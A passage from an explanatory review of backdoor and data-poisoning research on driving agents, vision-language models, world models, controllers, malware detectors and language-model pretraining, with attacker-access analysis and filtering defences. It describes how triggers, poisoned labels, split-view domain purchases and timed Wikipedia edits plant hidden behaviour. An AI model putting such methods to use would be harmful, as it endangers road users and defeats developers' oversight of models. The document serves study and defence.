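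Chen and colleagues attacked the driving decision itself, in agents trained by offline reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded drives and rewards instead of trying out actions. The attacker, perhaps a dishonest annotation contractor, adds recordings in which two other cars perform a set manoeuvre and the victim car suddenly turns left or brakes. The attacker also alters the recorded rewards so that the agent learns to treat that response as good. In the simplest manoeuvre, the two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side.

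The researchers needed many varied examples of each manoeuvre, so they described it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. Its operator $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in this period". The simultaneous pass is

$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{2} \mathbf{F}_{[a_i,\, b_i]}\big(p_i(t) \in R_i\big),$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the position of car $i$ at time $t$. The formula is true if each car enters its own small region of road, $R_i$, between times $a_i$ and $b_i$. Another operator, $\mathbf{G}$, means "throughout this period" and can require a car to stay in a region or keep out of it.

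Software can also score how nearly a simulated drive satisfies the formula. The usual method is

$$\text{score} = \min_i \; \max_{a_i \le t \le b_i} m_i(t),$$

where $m_i(t)$ is how far car $i$ is inside its region, with negative values if it is outside. If one car reaches its region but the other never gets closer than 20 metres, the score is −20. Chen and colleagues randomly varied the cars' starting positions and speeds until they got positive scores.

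The researchers also used the score to find near misses. An agent trained only on the trigger reacted whenever something similar happened, such as a single car passing, because the two look much alike in its input. They therefore added training drives that scored −15 or lower, in which the victim kept driving normally. These drives reduced the poisoned agents' failure rate in near-miss tests from 78–100% to at most 13%. Choosing near misses too close to the trigger slightly weakened the attack, presumably because the agent had to respond differently to almost identical situations.

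The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 10% and added an equal number of near-miss drives. The attacker therefore supplied roughly a fifth of the training set, a large share compared with the malware attacks.

The table shows how often five poisoned agents failed to reach their destination in a driving simulator, with and without the trigger. Each figure comes from 100 drives.

| Driving agent | Easy, no trigger | Easy, trigger | Medium, no trigger | Medium, trigger | Hard, no trigger | Hard, trigger |
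|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, copies recorded actions | 33% | 90% | 45% | 71% | 35% | 31% |
| BC-safe, copies only safe drives | 35% | 92% | 48% | 73% | 36% | 71% |
| BCQ, stays close to recorded actions | 0% | 69% | 28% | 83% | 37% | 78% |
| Coptidice, restrains its reward estimates | 0% | 100% | 15% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| CDT, a transformer with safety training | 15% | 73% | 32% | 69% | 34% | 65% |

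Coptidice was the only algorithm on which the trigger worked every time. On the hard routes, BC failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, so the attack did not work there. An unpoisoned BCQ agent completed every hard route, but the poisoned one failed on 37% of them even without the trigger, which a developer would surely notice.

These comparisons don't include unpoisoned agents facing the trigger cars, so the difficult traffic itself might have caused some failures. The near-miss tests make this less likely, since poisoned agents usually coped with similar traffic without the trigger.

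Chen and colleagues also used American traffic recordings from 2005 and 2006 to check how often their manoeuvres happen by chance. Simultaneous passes made up 0.13% of all passes. They consider this rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden, which may be true for one car. But if other vehicles passed a fleet's cars a hypothetical million times a day, the manoeuvre would occur about 1,300 times a day, and the company would soon see a pattern of unexplained left turns that it could investigate.

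### Vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models usually aim to change the models' text output, so the danger depends on whether the model controls the car or only provides advisory input to another network.

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) present BadVLMDriver, an attack triggered by everyday objects such as a football, a traffic cone or a red balloon. They used image-editing software to add the object to road scenes and a language model to rewrite sensible answers to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They trained the driving model on these examples and on matching ones with no trigger and a normal answer. The model learns from the contrast to link the dangerous advice to the object. Chen and colleagues similarly used near misses to teach their agents exactly which manoeuvre mattered.

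When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The rate of false activations was 0.3%, which would mean about 11 an hour if a car queried the model once a second. The attacker in this study supplied the finished model and controlled its training, so the result shows what a dishonest supplier could do, not what someone who can only contribute data could do. The models are from 2024 or earlier and are now old.

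#### Answers that take too long

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to delay the model's answer without changing it. The trigger was a faint reflection in the front camera's image, such as a bicycle reflected in glass. In the poisoned examples, the correct answer followed a long, irrelevant opening, either a funny story or a notice about updating the model.

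At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the opening text. In further tests on one model with two of the objects, the success rate was below 3% at a 5% poisoning rate and between 61% and 71% at 20%. The paper gives identical figures for both opening texts at three of the four poisoning rates in those tests, so they may not be separate measurements.

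The researchers measured the delay in words. In their example, answers averaged 176.7 words without the trigger and 228.8 with it. The extra distance a waiting car would travel is

$$d = v \cdot \frac{n}{r},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $n$ the number of extra words and $r$ the number of words the model produces per second. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres in each extra second. If the model produced 50 words a second (an assumed speed), the 52 extra words would take just over a second, and the car would travel about 29 metres.

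When the attack works, the delay is longer than that average. The trigger succeeded 28% of the time in this example, so if the other answers kept their normal length, each success added about 186 words. At the same assumed speed, that takes 3.7 seconds, during which the car travels 103 metres.

But even the normal answer would take 3.5 seconds, during which the car would travel 98 metres. No sensible design would wait that long before braking. The attack is more plausible against a slow advisory system, where the car would keep driving without advice it might have needed, such as a warning to keep away from a burning vehicle.

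#### Graffiti and a change of language

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined a visual trigger, graffiti added digitally to walls in the camera images, with a text trigger, a translation of the question (for example, from English into Chinese). The attacker wanted the model to begin its answer with chosen words when both triggers were present.

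In the detailed results, the attack succeeded 75% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2.5% and 100% of the time at 10%, on both sizes of model. These figures differ from the paper's summary, which reports 90% success at a 10% poisoning rate, and from its introduction, which links 90% to rates as low as 2.5%. The 90% is the larger model's average over three poisoning rates. The table shows the larger model's results, along with those for models that learned only one of the triggers.

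| Trigger, larger model | 2.5% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and translation | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Translation only | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% | 11.7% |

Translation accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. This makes the attack much less practical, because someone who paints a wall can't normally change the language of the questions that a car's software sends to its model. A passenger might be able to change it by talking to the car, but only if the car passed spoken requests to the same model.

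The success rates are also all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test questions. If so, a single question separates 95% from 100%.

Wang and colleagues say the poisoned models gave better ordinary answers than clean ones. On the smaller model, five of the seven scores for similarity to reference answers rose and two fell, so the evidence for an improvement is mixed. These results still suggest that a developer who checked only these scores would probably miss the backdoor.

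### A rider who disappears from the future

Some driving systems use a world model to predict the next few moments of video, then choose a path based on that prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned such a model so that it would predict an empty road when a delivery rider in a yellow helmet was approaching.

Each training example had eight frames from a car's front camera. The model saw the first four and learned to predict the rest. In poisoned examples, the researchers digitally added the rider to the first four frames and left the others alone. The model therefore trained on

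$$\big(T(x_1), T(x_2), T(x_3), T(x_4)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; (x_5, x_6, x_7, x_8),$$

where $x_i$ is an original frame and $T$ adds the rider. The last four frames are genuine video, so nothing in them looks wrong. The false part is the connection between the two halves, which teaches the model that this rider vanishes.

A separate action module turns the world model's internal representation of the future into waypoints, the points along the car's planned path. Shuai and colleagues trained this module only on clean driving data, but if the world model had removed the rider, the waypoints would not account for the rider.

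The table shows the share of test sequences in which the rider disappeared from all four predicted frames, the share in which the planned path was unsafe, and the share in which both happened. The rider was visible in all four input frames.

| World model | Rider disappeared | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poison | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poison | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

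Comparison with a clean model shows that poisoning caused most of the failures, though the clean model also lost the rider nearly one time in five. When the rider could be missing from some input frames, the combined success rate at 5% poisoning fell from 86.2% to 64.8%.

The nominal 5% was 1,707 poisoned sequences in each pass through the data, or about 6% of the 28,130 training sequences. It is exactly 5% only if one also counts the validation set. Most percentages in the table match counts out of 80, so the test set was probably small.

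The backdoor was not very selective, although Shuai and colleagues say it responds mainly to the intended rider. A rider in blue clothes produced the complete failure 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle did so 31.4% of the time. Ordinary cyclists might therefore be in danger even without an attacker present. A developer who tested the model with enough cyclists would have a good chance of noticing the problem, but the usual measures of video and path quality did not reveal it, because the poisoned models scored slightly better on them than the clean one.

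The unsafe paths came from single predictions. Shuai and colleagues counted a path as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have given way, and they state that they didn't measure collisions in a closed-loop test. In one illustration, they describe a straight path as resulting in a collision, but this is inferred from the planned path, which no real or simulated car drove.

### Poisoning the controller

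The controller that carries out the chosen path is often only a short formula with a few adjustable numbers. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues showed that poisoned data can plant a backdoor even in a controller this simple.

In adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, a common controller calculates the command $u_k$ at time step $k$ as

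$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j T_s + K_d \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}.$$

Here $e_k$ is the error in the distance and $T_s$ is the time between steps. The three terms respond to the current error, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. Engineers can calculate the three $K$ values from recorded drives, so an attacker who can alter the recordings can influence those values.

A controller that drove badly all the time would never leave the laboratory. Burbano and colleagues therefore altered the data so that the controller would overreact to one particular rhythm, as small pushes in time with a playground swing build up into a large movement. They wanted to maximise

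$$\lVert G \rVert_\infty = \sup_{\omega} \; \sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big),$$

the greatest amplification that the controlled car, $G$, gives to a disturbance at any frequency $\omega$. With one input and one output, $\sigma_{\max}$ is just the size of the output swing divided by the size of the input swing. In one poisoned cruise controller, it reached 14.31 decibels, which means that the most sensitive rhythm grew by a factor of $10^{14.31/20} \approx 5.2$.

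To keep the attack hidden, they changed only some of the measurements, limited the size of each change and rejected any change that made the controller unstable. They tested the attack on the controller above and on LQR, which combines several measurements, such as the distance and the relative speed.

#### Crashes in simulation and with small robots

The main test simulated three cars in a line at motorway or main-road speeds. The attacker drove the front car and repeatedly accelerated and braked. The middle car had clean cruise control and followed these changes in speed, which passed the pattern on to the poisoned car behind. If the attack worked, the poisoned car hit the middle one and the attacker could drive away.

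With the attacker's acceleration limited to 3 metres per second squared, the attack caused a crash in 33% of tests on the simpler controller and 78% on LQR. With limits between 3.5 and 5, it caused a crash every time on both. Clean controllers never crashed. The paper's headline success rate of 100% applies only to the harsher manoeuvres. Accelerating or braking at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, is rough enough for other drivers to notice.

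In one example, the poisoned car kept braking after the car ahead had begun to speed up, then accelerated to 100 km/h while the car ahead was slowing down. It hit that car at a relative speed of about 19 km/h. The attack also worked when the attacker's timing was imperfect. Moderate random noise in the manoeuvre did not change the number of crashes, and about 60% of them still happened with stronger noise.

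Burbano and colleagues also tried a lane-keeping controller, using patches on the road to disturb the car's measurement of its position. They report that the car went 62% into the next lane with the simpler controller and 43% with LQR. These figures are shares of the car's width, not of the number of tests. For a car 2.09 metres wide that touches the line when 0.755 metres off-centre, 62% means a deviation of

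$$0.755 + 0.62 \times 2.09 \approx 2.05 \text{ metres}.$$

The clean controllers scored 0%, but the researchers had chosen the strength of the disturbance so that a clean car would just touch the line. The experiment therefore shows that poisoning increased the deviation, but not that clean controllers are safe from road patches.

Finally, they put a poisoned cruise controller on a small robot that followed another at 1 metre per second. When the leading robot varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, half of the attacks caused a collision, and at 0.5 and 0.75, all of them did. The clean controller never crashed.

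### From a wrong output to a collision

Only some of these experiments let the model's actions change what it sensed next. The table compares how far each one followed the error.

| Attack | Test | Most serious result measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, graffiti and translation | Open-loop | Chosen words in an answer |
| Liu and colleagues, reflection | Open-loop | A longer answer |
| Ni and colleagues, everyday objects | Open-loop | A dangerous instruction in text |
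| Shuai and colleagues, disappearing rider | Open-loop | An unsafe planned path |
| Chen and colleagues, passing cars | Closed-loop, simulated | Failure to reach the destination |
| Burbano and colleagues, road patches | Closed-loop, simulated | Leaving the lane |
| Burbano and colleagues, rhythmic driving | Closed-loop, simulated and small robots | Collisions |

Chen and colleagues' failure rates count any failure to reach the destination, so they are not collision rates. They describe a car turning left into the roadside, which is a crash, but a car that brakes suddenly may just stop before the end of its route.

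An open-loop result can exaggerate the danger. A car with the poisoned world model would make a new prediction moments after the first, with the rider closer and larger in the image. If the rider reappeared in a later prediction soon enough, the car could still brake. But if the false prediction lasted one second at 50 km/h, the car would travel 13.9 metres, more than the roughly 12 metres it needs for an emergency stop. Whether it hit the rider would depend on how far away they were when the backdoor stopped working, which a test on separate video sequences can't measure.

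Open-loop tests can also miss an attack altogether. Each command from the controller that Burbano and colleagues poisoned may look reasonable for the distance and speed at that moment. But each command changes the next measurement, and the errors build up over several seconds until they cause a collision.

Even a closed-loop test can miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the manoeuvre that triggers it. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a tool that searches for dangerous driving situations, 30 times on each of their two poisoned cruise controllers and found only one crash in the 60 runs. At every step, Acero chose the action that most reduced the time to a collision, but the attack requires letting the gap grow before closing it quickly.

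The closed-loop results also come from simplified cars. Chen and colleagues' agents received accurate information about nearby vehicles from the simulator, so they never had to find the trigger cars in a camera image or handle one vehicle hiding another. The robots that collided were moving at walking pace, and Burbano and colleagues gave the simulated cars no separate way to detect the strange oscillation. A production car's emergency braking might prevent the same crash, or at least reduce the impact speed.

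## Whether attackers can get the access these attacks assume

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves. A real attacker has to get it there, and how hard that is depends on what else the attack requires.

Outsiders can change some malware labels, which once looked like the hardest thing for them to control. Severi and colleagues designed a clean-label attack because antivirus engines label most malware. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes small edits to files that changed the engines' verdicts but barely altered what a learned detector measures. The attacker only submits files and reads the resulting labels, without knowing anything about the detector that someone will later train. The attack targeted 60 programs, half of them malicious, by planting near-copies with the wrong labels. Eight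 types of detector trained on this data misclassified the originals 92% of the time on average. The poisoning rate was 0.06% for each program, or about 3.7% for all 60 together.

Those labels came from 13 antivirus engines in a controlled test. On VirusTotal, the edits made enough engines flag harmless files for them to be labeled malicious, but they didn't consistently hide malware from every engine. There is therefore better evidence that attackers can get legitimate software flagged than that they can get malware missed.

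The table compares the main attacks by what the attacker must do or know. Binary analysis has no row because researchers have published few poisoning experiments on compiled code.

| Attack | Adds or alters data | Controls labels | Queries the model | Knows its inputs or design | Supplies the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, malware | Yes | No | In one version | Yes, the features | No |
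| Tian and colleagues, malware | Yes | No | No | Yes, the features | No |
| Xin and colleagues, malware | Yes | No | Yes, for scores | Only that it reads raw bytes | No |
| Lan and colleagues, Android apps | Yes | Through antivirus engines | No | Yes, what the features leave out | No |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues, malware | Yes | Through antivirus engines | No | No | No |
| Han and colleagues, lane markings | Yes | In one version | No | In the other, how developers shrink images | No |
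| Parsons and Li, lidar | Yes | No | No | Uses a substitute network | No |
| Ni and colleagues, driving advice | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

Every attack in the table requires some influence over the training data. In malware detection, attackers can get this influence through VirusTotal, which by design accepts files from anyone and lets subscribers download them with their reports. But the attacker can't see which files a security company keeps. If the company keeps a share $s$ of them, an attacker who needs $k$ poisoned files in the training set must submit about $k/s$. If the company kept a hypothetical 1%, the attacker would have to submit about 3,000 files to get 30 into the set, and so many similar files might attract attention.

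In binary analysis, an attacker can publish code but must make the project attractive enough that developers collect it. Car companies keep most of their fleet data private, so outsiders are largely limited to staging scenes on the road or driving the cars whose data is recorded.

Access to the finished product helps an attacker meet some of the other requirements. An attacker can buy an antivirus program and test files on it, although the program may report only a verdict, not the score that Xin and colleagues' attack uses. Few people can experiment on a robotaxi's software this way.

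### Changing public data after its release

Developers in all three fields also use public data sets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could be certain of getting poisoned data into one.

Large image data sets are often lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the images. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list came out. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses. This is called split-view poisoning, because the developer gets different images from the ones the list's creators saw.

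At July 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in each data set studied. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,000. Newer lists had the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten data sets and recorded the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

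The attacker can't edit captions, but can replace images whose captions already contain the wrong label the attacker wants. In a local simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. The attack targeted one image and used no trigger, so it doesn't show how many images a backdoor would need.

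Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method because volunteers usually reverse malicious edits within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the software that makes them copies articles in a predictable order at a steady speed. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before the software copies it, and the snapshot keeps the false text even after volunteers correct the live page.

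These results are now several years old. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten data sets have adopted the integrity checks they recommended, but they also list three large data sets released in 2023 without any. Of the systems discussed here, vision-language models for driving are probably the most exposed, since they may be trained on this kind of image collection. Malware researchers usually identify each file by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a swapped file would be easy to spot. Developers who collect source code can likewise request an exact version of a project, but some may download the newest one.

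### Backdoors in pretrained models

A developer can also inherit a backdoor by building on someone else's model. Since security companies usually train their own malware detectors, this is mainly a risk in binary analysis and autonomous driving.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, because ordinary data rarely contain the trigger. In the simplified malware detector described earlier, only files that contain the trigger change the trigger's weight, so fine-tuning on data without such files leaves that weight unchanged.

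Developers sometimes leave the pretrained part of a network, called the encoder, unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Let $e$ be the encoder, $g$ the new classifier and $T$ the operation that adds the trigger. An attacker can train the encoder to turn every triggered input into nearly the same list of numbers, $v$, so that

$$g(e(T(x))) \approx g(v) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

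Every triggered input then gets the same answer, even though the attacker has never seen the classifier. However, the attacker may not know in advance which answer it will be.

When developers do retrain the whole network, the same parameters usually handle both ordinary and triggered inputs, so clean training can gradually weaken the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports this for a language model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. The speed of the decline varied with how the researchers had distributed the poisoned examples during training.

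An attacker may even be able to exploit fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor in pretrained image encoders that fine-tuning activates, so testing the model before fine-tuning might reveal nothing. It cites a 2022 paper titled "Fine-tuning is all you need to mitigate backdoor attacks", but also a 2025 paper describing backdoors that persist as a model continues to learn.

### Contractors and insiders

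Someone who labels training data can directly pair a trigger with a wrong label. Attacks that alter labels may need very few examples. Han and colleagues used 20 images against lane detectors. Assuming an annotator labels 500 images in an eight-hour day, falsifying 20 would take about 20 minutes.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also points out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though it says the practicality of this is less well studied. Zhao and colleagues add outside data vendors and federated learning as possible routes. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data, which makes it harder to find out who supplied the poison.

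Insiders have different opportunities in each field. Annotators of driving data can redraw a lane label or delete a pedestrian label. In a security company, an insider may be most useful to an attacker on the team that checks the company's own smaller collection of files, since developers are likely to trust those labels most. In binary analysis, an insider could tamper with the build tools or the saved labels.

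An employee also takes a greater personal risk than an anonymous uploader, because access records may identify them. Someone with wide access to a company's systems might find it easier to alter the finished model or steal information than to poison a training set and wait for a model to be trained on it.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Collecting more clean data makes poisoning harder only if the attack needs a fixed share of the training data rather than a fixed number of examples.

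In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this on language-model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Their 72 models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. They then measured whether the phrase made a finished model produce gibberish, using perplexity,

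$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) after seeing the earlier ones. Coherent text has low perplexity and random words have high perplexity. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share differed by a factor of more than 20.

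An attacker might easily get that many documents into a training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that carefully timed edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But Anthropic, which develops language models, cautions that the near-constant number may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that the main limit on attackers was already getting their data into the training set, not producing enough examples.

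There are good reasons to doubt that 250 examples would also be enough to poison a malware classifier. In the language-model experiments, the attacker wrote both the trigger and the text that followed it, which is like choosing the label. A clean-label attacker can't choose the label, and their success also depends on which files they pick.

The trigger phrase was also one that clean text would hardly ever contain, whereas a pattern in a program may occur naturally in malware. Suppose that $k$ harmless poisoned files and $m$ malicious files contain the pattern, and that the detector has no other evidence. The probability that a file with the pattern is malicious is then

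$$\frac{m}{m+k}.$$

If one malicious file in 100,000 contains the trigger pattern, a collection of one million malicious files has 10 of them, and adding 250 poisoned files lowers the probability that a file with the pattern is labeled malicious to about 4%. A collection of 100 million has 1,000 such files, so the same 250 poisoned files lower the probability only to 80%. The number of poisoned files therefore matters most when the trigger is unique to them, while their share of the collection matters more when the trigger also occurs in clean data.

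Studies of classifiers show that the amount of poison needed can vary widely. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports an attack success rate close to 100% on film reviews with 1% or 2% poison, but only about 60% on hate speech with 10%. These experiments can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because both rose together. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) mathematically analyzes backdoors planted with a single example.

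Poisoning more of the training data doesn't always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which raising the poisoned share can make a classifier learn a weak trigger better but a strong one worse. This might help explain why some malware backdoors became less effective as researchers added more poisoned files.

Even among language models, 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in models that operate software tools and found that none worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data.

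### The debate over realism

Even if all these results hold, an attacker might prefer evasion to poisoning because evasion works without any access to the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) compares the two directly. The attacker knew 10% of the training files and used a substitute model to find one change that would make many malicious Windows programs look harmless. The researchers first applied this change to malware without poisoning the detector, then used it as the trigger in a clean-label attack with 1,000 poisoned files, about 3% of the training data.

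The table shows the share of altered malware that the detector classified as benign. One substitute was a classifier with the same design as the detector, and the other was a small autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input.

| Largest change to a feature | Substitute model | Evasion alone | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of its range | Classifier | 77.7% | 85.5% |
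| A quarter of its range | Autoencoder | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Half of its range | Classifier | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Half of its range | Autoencoder | 92.5% | 84.7% |

Poisoning raised the attack's success rate by at most eight percentage points here, and lowered it when the attacker used the autoencoder. This is strong evidence that evasion often suffices without poisoning. But the researchers designed the change for evasion and only then reused it as a trigger, so the comparison may understate what poisoning can do. Tian and colleagues' triggers, for example, worked only after poisoning.

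The usual reply to the sceptic is that one backdoor can serve many attacks. Suppose that planting it takes $F$ hours, and that preparing each malicious file then takes $b$ hours, compared with $e$ hours for evasion. Poisoning saves work once the number of files exceeds

$$n = \frac{F}{e-b}.$$

With invented figures of $F = 400$, $e = 5$ and $b = 1$, that happens after 100 files. But the evasion attack in the table also used one change for many files. If attackers can reuse evasion in this way, $e is hardly larger than $b$, and planting a backdoor may never be worth the effort unless the vendor can block evasion.

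Retraining is another obstacle, because the backdoor disappears if a company trains a new model from scratch without the poisoned files. But if the company trains on a rolling 52 weeks of files, the poisoned ones can stay in the data for a year, and the attacker can submit more before they expire. The attacker also has to wait for the next release before the trigger works, and may not know whether the poisoned files were included until they try the trigger.

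An attacker can't tell from published success rates how likely a particular attempt is to work. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises the use of averages for attacks on chosen inputs, because some inputs are much harder to target than others. A criminal who needs to get one particular program past a malware detector could have a much lower chance of success than the average.

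The public record of real attacks also supports the sceptics. Carlini and colleagues searched two data sets for signs of split-view poisoning, namely domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The only match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements. Their latest copy of LAION-400M dated from August 2022, so the search doesn't cover later years. The ransomware variants on VirusTotal did flood a shared source of training data, but nobody has published evidence that they damaged a model. In the 2026 attacks on malware labels, the researchers trained the poisoned detectors themselves.

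A successful backdoor might also leave very little evidence. Severi and colleagues' tree ensemble missed 1.67% of malware even without poisoning. If one malicious file in 1,000 carried a trigger and all of those files got through, the miss rate would rise only to about 1.77%. An analyst who later found one of these files would probably blame evasion or an ordinary detection error, and would have little reason to check the training data. An attack could therefore go unnoticed, but this isn't evidence that one has happened.

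## Finding and removing poisoned data and backdoors

A working backdoor leaves so little evidence that a company can't rely on noticing one in use. To protect itself, the company can control where its data come from, filter the training set, limit how much a few examples can influence training, and inspect the finished model. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Nearly 60% of the defences start from a finished model, 33% act during training, and very few act before training. Security companies usually train their own malware detectors, so they could use defences at any of these stages.

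### Controlling the source

A company that records who submitted each file can limit how many it accepts from one source. If it later suspects a source, it can remove that source's files and retrain. But Tian and colleagues needed only 30 poisoned files, so the limit would have to be very low, and an attacker can get around it by opening many accounts. Integrity checks detect files swapped after collection, but not files poisoned before it. Waiting a month for better labels doesn't stop a clean-label attack, because the poisoned files are already labeled correctly.

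A car company that trains only on its own fleet's recordings has more control over its training data, but its cars would still record a road scene staged by an attacker. Replacing suspect data with generated data can make things worse, as it did in Lazrag and colleagues' experiment with point clouds.

### Filtering the training set

Sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. An isolation forest does this by looking for files that are easy to separate from the rest. The software takes a small random sample of files, often 256, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting each group until every file is alone. A file with unusual values tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The software repeats this with many samples and gives file $x$ the score

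$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar{h}(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate the file and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a sample of $n$ files. For 256 files, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A file that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores about 0.76. The company then removes the highest-scoring files.

Spectral signatures rely on the fact that poisoned examples share a trigger, which may push them all in the same direction. For every example in a class, the defender takes the network's internal representation $r_i$, a list of numbers, and subtracts the class average $\mu$. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each example's score is

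$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \mu) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

Activation clustering also uses the network's internal representations. Suppose an attacker has labelled stop signs that carry a trigger as speed limits. The mislabelled stop signs produce a different pattern of activity inside the network from genuine speed-limit signs, because the network detects a stop sign and a trigger. The defender collects this activity for all the images labelled "speed limit" and divides the images into two groups with a clustering algorithm. If the groups are clearly separate, and especially if one is much smaller, the smaller one may be poison.

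### Why these methods work less well on files

The road-sign example depends on wrong labels, but in a clean-label attack on a malware detector, the poisoned files really are harmless, so they differ less obviously from the other files labeled harmless.

Harmless programs also vary much more than pictures of speed-limit signs do, since the benign class includes games, printer drivers, installers and in-house company tools. The direction of greatest variation may just separate large programs from small ones. Dense clusters also occur naturally, for example when the data contain many versions of one program. Severi and colleagues found it hard to distinguish these clusters from those an attack creates.

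Many defences need a neural network, but some malware detectors are ensembles of decision trees, which have no internal activity to examine. Severi and colleagues so applied the filters to the file features themselves. They adapted activation clustering by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need the number of groups set in advance.

Severi and colleagues also had to limit the filters to the 32 features that mattered most to the detector. With all the features, an isolation forest found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files, 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs and none of the poisoned Android apps. This is expected, because the forest picks the features it splits on at random. If the trigger uses 17 of 2,351 features, fewer than one split in 100 falls on a trigger feature. Limiting the features solves this only if the attacker chose features that matter to the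 detector, and Severi and colleagues assumed the defender would know that the attacker had done so.

The table shows their results for the tree ensemble after an attack with 6,000 poisoned files and a 17-feature trigger. The rare trigger values came from their independent strategy and the common ones from their combined strategy, which copies combinations found in benign files. Accuracy is the share of triggered malware that the detector caught.

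| Trigger values | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59.4% | 99.2% |
| Rare | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59.4% | 74.2% |
| Rare | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Common | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Common | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83.2% | 84.3% |
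| Common | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83.2% | 79.3% |

The isolation forest removed every poisoned file with rare values, along with about 4% of the 300,000 harmless files. Because the filter removes the most unusual harmless programs, a detector trained on the remaining files may raise more false alarms.

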